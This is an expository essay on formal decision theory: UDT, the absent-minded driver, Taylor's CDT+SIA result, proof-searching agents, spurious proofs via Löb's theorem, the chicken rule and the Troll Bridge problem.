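Demski relied on a theorem Jessica Taylor had proved about agents without memory. A well-known puzzle about such agents is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver comes to junction X and, if he continues, to junction Y. He gets 0 for exiting at X, 4 for exiting at Y, and 1 for continuing past both. The junctions look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

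If he can't randomise, he must do the same thing at both junctions. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so before setting out he plans to continue. *Paradox of the Absentminded Driver* reproduces Piccione and Rubinstein's account of why the driver would abandon this plan. When he reaches a junction, he knows he has been planning to continue, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at X or Y. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But a driver who reasons this way will do so at X, so he exits there and gets 0.

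He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, his expected payoff is

*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so it peaks at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The narrator of *The Absent Minded Variations*, a short story about the problem, finds this better than 1, "though not by much".

The planner and the driver on the road still disagree. For every visit to X there are *p* visits to Y, so it seems natural for a driver at a junction to assign X a probability of 1/(1 + *p*). Averaging the expected payoffs from each junction with this probability gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. Using this value lowers his true expected payoff to about 1.28. A commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explained that the average counts a trip through both junctions twice, although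 it pays only once. The story's narrator removes the discrepancy by adding a place Z, where a driver who has exited at X waits out the second step. The driver then exists at both steps whatever he does, so the divisor no longer depends on *p* and the average again peaks at 2/3.

Dai thought that in problems like this, UDT amounts to finding the best plan and following it at each junction. One participant in the discussion agreed that this works but found that it didn't satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe, because UDT never computes a probability of being at X.

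UDT1.1 can't carry out the best plan with only the deterministic maps described so far. The driver has the same input at both junctions, so the only maps are "continue" and "exit", and the better one yields 1. Dai solved this by adding a random string to the input. The world program gives S one string at X and another at Y, and S maximises its average payoff over all possible strings by returning "exit" on a third of them.

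Dai presented this as the UDT1 solution, but S has to choose a whole map from strings to outputs to find it. At the best mixture, continuing and exiting have almost exactly the same value on any single string. An agent that decided one string at a time could break this near-tie the same way every time and always exit. Instead of using random strings, a policy can assign probabilities to outputs, as Taylor does.

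### Best acts and best policies

Taylor stated her result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the agent moves through a series of states. In each state it sees an observation and takes an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy π depends only on its current observation, which several states may share. The run ends at a terminal state, which has a utility. Taylor assumes that the expected length of a run is finite.

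"Cartesian" means the agent stands apart from its environment and affects it only by acting. A predictor that simulates the agent therefore appears as another state in which the agent acts. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both fit the definition when Omega is treated this way.

SIA is the self-indication assumption, a rule for agents that don't know where they are. Here it tells the agent to weight each state by the number of times it expects to visit that state. Write *F*(*s*) for the expected number of visits to state *s* under π, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the expected utility of taking action *a* in *s* and following π afterwards. The score of an action on observation *o* is then

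score(*o*, *a*) = Σ *F*(*s*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*), summing over the states *s* in which the agent sees *o*

A policy is locally optimal if, on every observation, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest score. A causal decision theorist would check a policy this way, changing one act and assuming the rest of the policy stays the same. A policy is globally optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility from the start. Taylor identifies UDT with choosing a globally optimal policy, which is what UDT1.1 does. She proves that every globally optimal policy is locally optimal and notes that the reverse doesn't hold.

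The proof looks at a small change in the policy. Suppose that π isn't locally optimal. Then on some observation *o* it sometimes takes an action *a*, although another action *b* has a higher score. Move a tiny amount of probability ε from *a* to *b*. Each time the agent visits a state *s* with observation *o*, it gains about ε × (*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)), and it expects to visit *s* *F*(*s*) times. The total gain is therefore about

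ε × (score(*o*, *b*) − score(*o*, *a*))

which is positive. The new policy is better than π from the start, so π wasn't globally optimal.

For the absent-minded driver, *F*(X) = 1 and *F*(Y) = *p*. Continuing scores 4 − 2*p* and exiting scores 4*p*. Mixing the two is locally optimal only if the scores are equal, which happens only at *p* = 2/3, the planner's answer. Always continuing isn't locally optimal, because at *p* = 1 exiting scores 4 and continuing scores only 2. Always exiting isn't either. So a driver who can't randomise has no locally optimal policy, even though always continuing is the better of his two plans. The theorem needs random policies because its proof shifts a little probability from one action to another. Commenters on Taylor's post traced versions of the result back to Piccione and Rubinstein's paper and to a 1997 reply by the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart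 and Motty Perry.

The reverse fails because the local test holds the rest of the policy fixed, so it can't detect an improvement that requires two changes at once. Dai illustrated this with different payoffs for the driver: 1 for exiting at X, 0 for exiting at Y and 2 for continuing past both. A driver who always exits knows he is at X, and if he continued there, his later self would still exit at Y and get 0. His policy therefore passes the test with a payoff of 1, although always continuing would yield 2. If he continues with probability *p*, his expected utility is 1 − *p* + 2*p*², which falls as *p* rises from zero and doesn't get back above 1 until *p* passes ½, so no small change helps. In the coin game, "take $10 on both sides" also passes the local test, because an agent that switched to $20 on only one side would get nothing.

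Taylor's local condition is easy to confuse with UDT1. Demski's 2019 post *CDT=EDT=UDT* at first equated UDT1 with CDT plus SIA, and UDT1.1 with CDT plus SIA plus coordination. Dai replied with a counterexample, the driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2. A driver using UDT1 continues, because choosing the output for the driver's single input changes what happens at both junctions. Demski accepted the correction.

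Dai then ranked the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's instances. CDT with SIA can't coordinate even instances that make the same observation. EDT can, when combined with the self-sampling assumption, which divides each history's probability equally among the agent's instances in it. Caspar Oesterheld had shown, in a comment on Taylor's post, that the best policies are consistent with this combination too. Dai thought UDT1 could probably coordinate some instances that make different observations, but other cases seemed to need UDT1.1.

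Taylor was partly looking for a more direct way to compute what a UDT agent does, since searching for the best policy may be slow. Her theorem doesn't provide one, because an agent that finds a locally optimal policy still needs a way to check that the policy is the best one overall. She also didn't know how to extend the analysis beyond Cartesian environments, for example to an agent that simulates its own predictor.

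The theorem also does not show that an agent should follow the globally best policy. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that another policy can have higher expected utility once the agent updates on its observation, and thought this was the familiar disagreement over counterfactual mugging. The commenter listed stability as an advantage of the UDT policy, because an agent that follows it has no reason to rewrite itself or hide evidence from its later self.

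### The number of maps, and who shares them

An agent with |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs has |Y|^|X| maps. The copy game has 2² = 4 maps. An agent with ten on-off sensors, no memory and two possible outputs has 1,024 inputs and 2^1024 maps, a number with 309 digits. UDT1 would compare only two outputs for each input it received.

Memory makes this worse. Nesov objected that a single map can't represent a strategy that interacts with its environment, where each output affects the next input. Dai answered that the input already includes everything the agent remembers, so the map can specify a different output for every possible past. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of inputs, which squares the number of maps. The set *I* in McAllister's version needn't contain every conceivable map. A smaller set would shorten the search, but the agent would find only the best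 map in that set. UDT1.01 goes further and doesn't guarantee a best map.

Dai described his fix as straightforward only where every agent has the same source code and preferences. Slepnev tried to relax the requirement about code. He argued that when all the players have the same utility function, a player can follow the simplest equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility. The others needn't be copies, as long as they are rational enough, because nobody has an incentive to cheat. Choosing the simplest equilibrium replaces the shared tie-break. Another commenter objected that this still assumes something about the other players. If they have all settled on a different answer, a player who follows the best joint plan alone may do worse than one who goes along with them. Slepnev agreed that a player is at most justified in making the assumption, and said he kept changing his mind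 about the idea.

Different preferences cause more trouble. Dai gave an example in which two agents, identical except for their preferences, each choose C or D and can't randomise:

| | Second agent plays C | Second agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent plays D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

As in the copy game, both agents want to avoid matching, but each prefers to be the one who plays D. If each works out the best joint plan by its own preferences and does its part, both play D and get nothing. A shared tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because neither agent regards the two good outcomes as tied.

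Dai had hoped that agents who pursued their own preferences while taking logical correlation into account would reach a result that was good and fair for everyone. The copy game made him doubt this, because logical correlation didn't seem to be enough even for two copies that wanted the same thing. He suggested that designers might instead have to both specify a fair way of merging preferences and work out how to get agents to join such an arrangement.

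## Proof-based UDT: finding the best option by searching for proofs

People discussing UDT1 kept returning to M, the mathematical intuition that nobody had specified. In 2010, Slepnev replaced M with an exact method, a search for formal proofs. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes his agent, which knows its own source code and that of its world, and looks for a proof of what would follow from an option. Slepnev credited Nesov's idea of "ambient control" and Dai's UDT, on which it was based. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Ambient decision theory* describes the approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition.

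### Proofs about programs

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference, written so precisely that a computer can check a proof line by line. Proof-based UDT usually relies on Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. PA's formulas are only about numbers, but one can encode any string of symbols, including a program, as a number. "Program *p* returns 7" then becomes a statement of arithmetic. If *p* does return 7, PA can prove it by tracing the run step by step. PA can also prove facts about *p* without tracing its run, and the agent mostly needs proofs of this second kind.

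The simplest proof search goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a valid proof, and records what the valid ones prove.

To prove anything about its own output, the agent needs its own source code. A program can't contain a complete quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program. Programmers get around this with a trick called quining, which works as follows:

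1. Write a template with a blank in it. Its instructions are to take the text quoted in the blank, put a quotation of that text into the text's own blank, and call the result *s*.
2. Fill the blank with a quotation of the template.

When the program runs, *s* is identical to the program's full source code, and the program can pass it to the proof search. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein cite a general result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, to show that the self-referring program they need exists.

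### Two versions of the algorithm

Slepnev's model has two programs, neither of which takes an input. agent() returns a number that stands for an action. world() calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. With *L* as the maximum length of a proof, the agent runs:

```
agent():
    for every valid proof of length up to L:
        if it proves "agent() = a implies world() = u":
            record the pair (a, u)
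    return the a from the pair with the largest u
```

The agent finishes the whole search before it acts. agent() only lists and checks proofs and never runs world() or itself, so two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma don't call each other forever, as a commenter worried they would. The post didn't specify what happens if the search finds nothing. When someone asked, Slepnev suggested returning a random action or zero.

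In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein search over policies instead. Their environment program E() computes an outcome, and the agent's program A() computes a policy π. The designer supplies a finite list of policies and a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst:

```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, best first:
        for each policy π:
            if PA proves "A() = π implies E() = o":
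                return π
    return the first policy in the list
```

This search starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome, and it stops as soon as it finds a proof. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy in dictionary order. An agent that uses this procedure on itself is defined by A() = UDT(E, A), and quining makes that circular definition possible. The agent then takes the action that the policy assigns to its observation, as in UDT1.1.

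Soares and Fallenstein don't limit the length of proofs, so a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. They therefore assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program ever stops. They find this acceptable because they aim to define the best policy, not to offer a practical way to compute it.

### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program, in which 1 means taking the opaque box alone and 2 means taking both:

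```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The program calls agent() once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. The proof for one-boxing is short:

1. Suppose agent() = 1.
2. Then agent() is not 2, so box2 = 1,000,000.
3. For the same reason, the last line adds nothing to box2.
4. So agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000.

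The proof for two-boxing has the same form:

1. Suppose agent() = 2.
2. Then box2 = 0.
3. The last line adds the 1,000 in box1.
4. So agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000.

Neither proof depends on how agent() works. If *L* is large enough for the search to find both proofs, the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box.

As long as PA proves only true statements, the agent can't find a proof that two-boxing yields more than a million. The concern arises because, in formal logic, "P implies Q" counts as true whenever P is false. Since the agent in fact returns 1, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000" is true, and an agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes. But if the agent did find one and returned 2, the code shows that world() would return 1,000. The implication would then be false, so PA would have proved a false statement.

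Slepnev explains that the theorem the agent acts on has to be correct because the agent makes its premise true by acting. Theorems about the actions it rejects have no such guarantee, so a valid proof can make a rejected option look worse than it is. Such spurious proofs need separate treatment.

The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove if it is true, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agent's inability to prove "agent() = 1" is useful, because otherwise it could also prove "agent() = 2 implies world() = u" for any *u*, provided the length limit allowed a slightly longer proof. Someone outside the system who assumes that PA is sound can prove that the agent takes one box.

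The policy version gives the same answer. There are no observations, so a policy is just an action, and the possible outcomes are 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. Neither action can be proved to lead to 1,001,000, because the agent would then take that action and get less. The search moves on to 1,000,000, finds a proof that one-boxing leads to it, and stops.

### Why true statements are not enough

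A commenter on Slepnev's post considered an agent that asks for probabilities of logical statements instead of proofs, much as UDT1 does. Suppose that world() returns 1,000 if the agent picks action 1 and 5 if it picks action 2. The agent consults a routine that assigns 99% to each of these statements:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 5

The agent picks action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because its premise is false. The routine would have scored very well if the designer had graded it by how little probability it gave to falsehoods, yet it led the agent to get 995 less than it could have.

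This is a serious problem for specifying M by requiring it to be accurate. One participant concluded that the distinction between truth and provability might be "the heart of decision theory". The proof-based agent needs a derivation of "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1", and the statement can be true without one.

### Counterfactual mugging

For counterfactual mugging, the environment program has to contain both results of the coin toss. The agent has two policies, "pay when asked" and "refuse when asked". With Nesov's original stakes, the environment can be written as:

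```
E():
    tails = -100 if A() is "pay when asked", otherwise 0
    heads = 10000 if predict() = "pay", otherwise 0
    return (tails + heads) / 2
```

Here predict() is Omega's forecasting program. Suppose PA can prove that it returns "pay" exactly when A() is "pay when asked". Four averages are conceivable, and the search takes them from the top:

- 5,000 would mean winning the prize without being willing to pay. Neither policy provably leads to it.
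- 4,950 would mean paying on tails and winning on heads. "Pay when asked" provably leads to it, so the search stops here.
- 0 and −50 remain unexamined.

The proof at 4,950 starts from the assumption that A() is "pay when asked". The tails branch is then worth −100, and the heads branch is worth 10,000 because predict() must return "pay". Half their sum is 4,950. The agent looks up "Omega is asking for $100" in its policy and hands over the money.

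The agent uses its observation only in that last step. It never adds "the coin landed tails" to PA as an axiom, and E() always gives each branch a weight of one half.

The same method can handle an Omega that sometimes makes mistakes, if the designer can list the possibilities. E() could average over 100 equally weighted versions of Omega, of which 99 predict correctly and one always predicts incorrectly. PA can then prove that paying averages 4,900 and refusing averages 50.

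In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), said that UDT can use any prior and that he preferred small ones made for the problem at hand. Nesov replied that these toy problems contained no prior, only a definition of utility. Either description fits E(), where the one-half weights are part of the program.

### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Nesov examined this kind of control in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). A control problem normally has a variable to set, such as the position of a dial, and a rule for how the result depends on it. world() has no such variable because it is a constant program, meaning that it takes no input and its code alone determines its output. The calls to agent() don't provide one either, since each call can be replaced with agent()'s own code, and then nothing in world() stands out as the part to adjust.

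To show why this matters, Nesov changed Newcomb's problem so that the predictor runs a different program, agent2(). It is known to return the same value as agent() but needn't look anything like it:

```
world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

If the agent thinks it controls only the visible call to agent(), two-boxing looks better by 1,000 whatever agent2() returns, just as it does to a causal agent. A proof-based agent can first prove that agent2() = agent(). It can then complete the two proofs from the original problem, so it takes one box.

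This also answers a commenter who asked Slepnev why the agent needs proofs, when it could replace agent() with each possible number in turn, run world(), and keep the number that gives the best result. Slepnev agreed that this works when every dependence appears as an explicit call, and conceded that his method added little in such cases. His method helps when the world contains a program like agent2(). Nesov pointed out that the agent could even be a third program, agent3(), that world2() never calls. If agent3() can prove that its output matches those of the other two, it can decide in the same way.

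Nesov therefore advised against writing the dependence into the statement of a problem. He considered a world3(action) that takes the agent's choice as a parameter but still uses agent2() for the prediction. This draws attention to the choice's effect through the parameter and away from its effect through the prediction, although both matter equally. He proposed putting the agent back in place of the parameter, forgetting where it was inserted, and letting the agent work out all the dependences by proof.

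Nesov argued that the agent can control the output of world2() even though that output is already definite. The agent usually can't infer statements such as "agent() = 1" in advance, but it can make them true by deciding. Its decision also settles whatever follows from them, including the output of world2(). Nesov called a proven statement that justifies an action a "moral argument". In this problem, the moral argument for one-boxing joins two implications: if the agent takes action 1, world2() returns 1,000,000, and if it takes action 2, world2() returns 1,000. Nesov's term "ambient control" refers to the agent not acting from any single place. Part of the agent's task is to discover which parts of the world depend on its decision.

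The dependence can be purely logical, with no causal path from the agent's action to the outcome. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the example of a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the search starts at 0. An agent that pays would face the virus, so paying doesn't lead to 0. An agent that refuses provably never faces it, so the search returns "refuse". The agent's action can't alter the copy the researcher has already studied, but the proof needs only a logical link between the two programs.

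Proof is more flexible than comparing source code. *Loebian cooperation version 2* begins with a program that uses quining to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only when its opponent's code is identical to its own. One extra comment in the opponent's code would make the program defect. The post then uses a proof checker so that differences in coding style or comments no longer matter. But a proof-based agent still needs a theorem, and it may not have one when it faces a stranger who merely tends to think as it does.

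### The costs

Slepnev's agent has complete information about a deterministic world. Averaging over a known list of possibilities, as in counterfactual mugging, relaxes this assumption only a little, because someone still has to write each possibility as a program and give it a weight. Slepnev agreed with a critic that a model that couldn't handle limited information would be useless in practice, and said he wanted to see what worked in very idealised conditions first.

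The search would also take far too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols, and a formal proof about even a small program is likely to be much longer than that. A commenter doubted that the literal algorithm could finish Slepnev's own Newcomb example. Slepnev had called the algorithm "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might not find every proof itself but accept some from elsewhere, for instance by reading books on game theory. *SUDT*, a post offering a toy theory for simple problems about copies and observers, calls his logical models "rather heavyweight" for that purpose.

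The agent's designer also has to choose *L*. If it is too small, the agent may find a proof for a mediocre action but not for the best one, or find no proof and fall back on its default. The puzzle programs in *AI cooperation in practice* search all proofs up to size 3^^^^3, a number far too large to write out in digits. A huge limit is harmless in theory, but it can hurt an agent whose predictor has less computing power than the agent does.

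Slepnev claimed that his algorithm was optimal only for worlds that depend solely on agent()'s return value. If world() can read the agent's source code or measure its running time, it can single out any particular agent for a low payoff, so no algorithm does well in every such world.

Proof-searching agents also have difficulty dealing with each other. Two identical programs do cooperate in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, because each can easily prove that their moves match. Soares and Fallenstein work through this case with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the programs' search stops at 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. But Slepnev thought that a slight asymmetry in the payoffs would "break everything". Each player would then need to prove what the other will choose. Proving that a player will choose a given action requires showing that the player won't find a proof of something better,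 and this requires assuming that the player's proof system is consistent.

Requiring the agent to prove an exact utility is also restrictive. In one of Slepnev's test problems, action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and the agent gets another $1 if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. B is better, but PA can't prove that the extra dollar will never arrive, so the agent can't prove that B yields exactly $10. Nesov suggested letting the agent prove that A yields $5 or $6 and B yields $10 or $11, then compare the ranges.

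Another commenter then made the ranges overlap. A now pays $5, or $11 if anyone ever proves the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP. B pays $10, or $15 if anyone ever proves that P = NP. The commenter thought A was probably the better choice, but this depends on how likely each proof is, and the agent has no probabilities for logical statements.

Finally, the method works much better for an agent's own options than for another agent's. Slepnev warned that an agent reasoning about another agent this way would "fail miserably". In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program's options are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. PA can therefore prove that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove that "the program returns Med" implies any payoff, including 3. If the search tries Med before High, it reports Med as the best option. This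 mistake can't happen when the program runs the search on itself, because it would then return Med, and PA would have proved a false statement.

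## Spurious proofs and how they are prevented

Even a valid proof can mislead a proof-based agent about an option it rejects. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. If it proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true simply because the agent doesn't take the $10, but the agent gets $5 less than it could have.

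This is the five-and-ten problem, and the misleading proof is called spurious. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), Benya Fallenstein first pointed out that such proofs threaten UDT. Slepnev illustrated the danger with an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and, if it is valid, takes the action it shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid but spurious proof. An agent that searches for proofs itself can have the same problem, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

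### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P" and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P:

if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P

PA can also prove the theorem itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

The result is surprising because anyone who trusts PA will accept □P → P for every P, yet PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself, as an essay in the review Inference explains.

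Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA can't prove P, then PA with "not P" added as an axiom is consistent. If PA could prove □P → P, this larger theory could infer from "not P" that PA can't prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do that, so PA can't prove □P → P either.

### Why the agent takes $5

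Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this agent and universe:

```
A():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof with x > y turns up, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default. But let P be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0", and consider the following argument:

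1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. U() also returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. "A() = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
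7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". By Löb's theorem, an agent with this rule can prove that it will take the $5, although such a proof is no reason to take it.

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but this agent's search is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for limited searches. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the agent always takes the $5 if it searches long enough.

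### Which agents escape

The agent in *Embedded Agency* treats the two bills differently, since finding a proof can only make it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proofs about the outcomes of its actions and takes the better action. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proofs are very short.

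This safeguard is unreliable. A genuine proof has to work through the code of U(), so it gets longer if U() is rewritten as a more complicated program that does the same thing. A spurious proof can skip most of that code, so its length barely changes. If U() is complicated enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identified what PA must establish about the search for the spurious argument to work. The agent here uses the first payoff it can prove for each action:

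1. PA proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 5", and the agent finds this proof.
2. Suppose that PA proves A() = 5. It then also proves A() ≠ 10, and therefore "A() = 10 implies U() = 0".
3. The agent finds this second implication, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
4. So if A() = 5 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The third step requires that a proof of the $0 payoff exists and that PA can prove the agent would find it before a proof of any other payoff for taking the $10. If this step were always available, one could use the same argument to prove A() = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

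Benson-Tilsen then analysed agents that have a halting oracle and so find every proof that exists. The designer chooses only the order in which such an agent tries possible payoffs for each action. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 if the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. For example, it wrongly takes the $5 if it starts with $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill.

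A designer who knows just the possible actions and payoffs can guarantee the best result only by making the agent try the highest possible payoff first for every action. Soares and Fallenstein's policy search does this, because it starts from the best outcome. Slepnev's 2010 agent also takes the $10 if its limit on proof length is high enough to include the genuine proofs. It collects all the payoffs it can prove for an action and acts on the largest, so a spurious proof of $0 makes no difference once it has found the genuine proof of $10.

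### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent, before it compares payoffs, immediately take any action that the theory proves it will not take. He worked this out in April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It became known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe.

Suppose PA proves that the agent will not do *a*. The rule then makes the agent do *a*, so PA has proved a false statement. Even if PA proved this about several actions, the agent would take the first one it checked, and PA would still have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists for any action.

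The rule also prevents spurious proofs about the $10. PA can prove the true statement "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" from the code of U(). If PA could also prove "A() = 10 implies U() = 0", the two would together imply that A() is not 10, which the rule excludes. The Löbian argument also fails, because it depends on showing that the agent takes the $5 if it provably takes the $5. With the rule, if PA proved A() = 5, it would also prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent would respond by taking the $10.

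In a sound theory, the rule never actually comes into force. It works by changing what the theory can prove about the agent.

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen's result on search order suggests that something like the rule may be unavoidable for agents of this kind, because trying the highest payoff first has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, PA could also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff, so the agent would take it anyway.

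### Slepnev's halting-oracle model

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) combines the chicken rule with an oracle that decides whether a chosen formal theory, such as PA, proves any given statement. The agent needs the oracle to confirm that no proof of A() ≠ *a* exists.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, find for each action *a* a utility *u* such that PA proves "A() = *a* implies U() = *u*". Return the action with the highest *u*.

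If some action has no provable utility, the agent's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

In Newcomb's problem, PA can again prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose it could also prove that one-boxing yields $42. It could then prove that the agent doesn't one-box. But the first stage would respond to that proof by making the agent one-box, so PA would have proved something false and would be unsound. If PA is sound, the agent can find only the correct figures and takes one box. Slepnev at first wrote "inconsistent" instead of "unsound", but a reader corrected him, since a theory can prove something false about the agent without contradicting itself.

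The same argument applies to any world in which PA can prove a utility for each action. PA can't prove two different utilities for one action, so the agent takes the action with the highest provable utility. As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, PA can't derive the agent's output, here because it would have to prove that the first stage doesn't take effect.

The 2010 agent had no comparable guarantee. Slepnev called its length limit a "magic constant" that one can't derive from the universe program, so for each problem someone had to show that the agent would find the intended proofs within that limit. Removing the limit doesn't help, because an agent that stops at the first proofs it finds may stop at a spurious one. A designer can add the chicken rule to a limited search, but the search for proofs of A() ≠ *a* must then allow longer proofs than the search for utilities. Otherwise the agent might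 find two conflicting utilities for an action and miss the longer proof of A() ≠ *a* that combines them.

A reader asked whether one could instead define an implication as spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove its premise. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Even with the oracle, games between players who have different payoffs or run different programs remain difficult, because PA often can't prove a utility for every action. When a reader suggested treating the missing utilities as zero, Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal.

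### What the rejected action would lead to

Under the chicken rule, PA can't prove two different utilities for one action, but the utility it does prove may still be strange. The reason involves models of PA, which are mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but in some others the formula for "PA is inconsistent" is true. PA proves an implication exactly when it holds in every model, so an agent that evaluates an action by proof is considering every model in which it takes that action.

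If the agent doesn't in fact take an action, the models in which it does are unusual. In each of them, the formula for "PA proves that the agent won't take this action" is true, so the chicken rule makes the agent take the action.

Fallenstein devised a problem in which this affects the result. There are two actions and three outcomes:

- Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome.
- Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1. In that case it leads to the worst.

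An agent that simply takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but a proof-based agent using PA takes action 2. Suppose PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent takes it anyway. The agent can prove that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so it must either have proved that action 1 leads to something at least as good or have followed the chicken rule. In both cases PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, which means that action 1 does lead to the worst outcome. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent avoids it.

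This agent meets Slepnev's standard of optimality, since it takes the action that PA proves to be best, but what PA proves about action 1 seems wrong. One can object that the problem is unfair because its result depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. An agent that uses a stronger theory than PA can avoid this trap, but one can build a similar trap for that theory.

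### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents a better-known problem of this kind. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", which in the basic version means that PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for taking the stream, and −10 if the troll blows up the bridge.

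The agent takes the option for which it can prove the highest utility. It avoids the usual spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but it refuses to cross the bridge:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that the stream yields 0. It crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields something at least as good.
3. Crossing can't have two different utilities, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
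4. PA can then prove anything about what crossing yields, including that it yields 10. PA can verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross. It therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
5. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

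The agent therefore takes the stream. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge would have been safe. One reader noticed that Demski's wording applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The version above avoids this by applying the theorem to the whole statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

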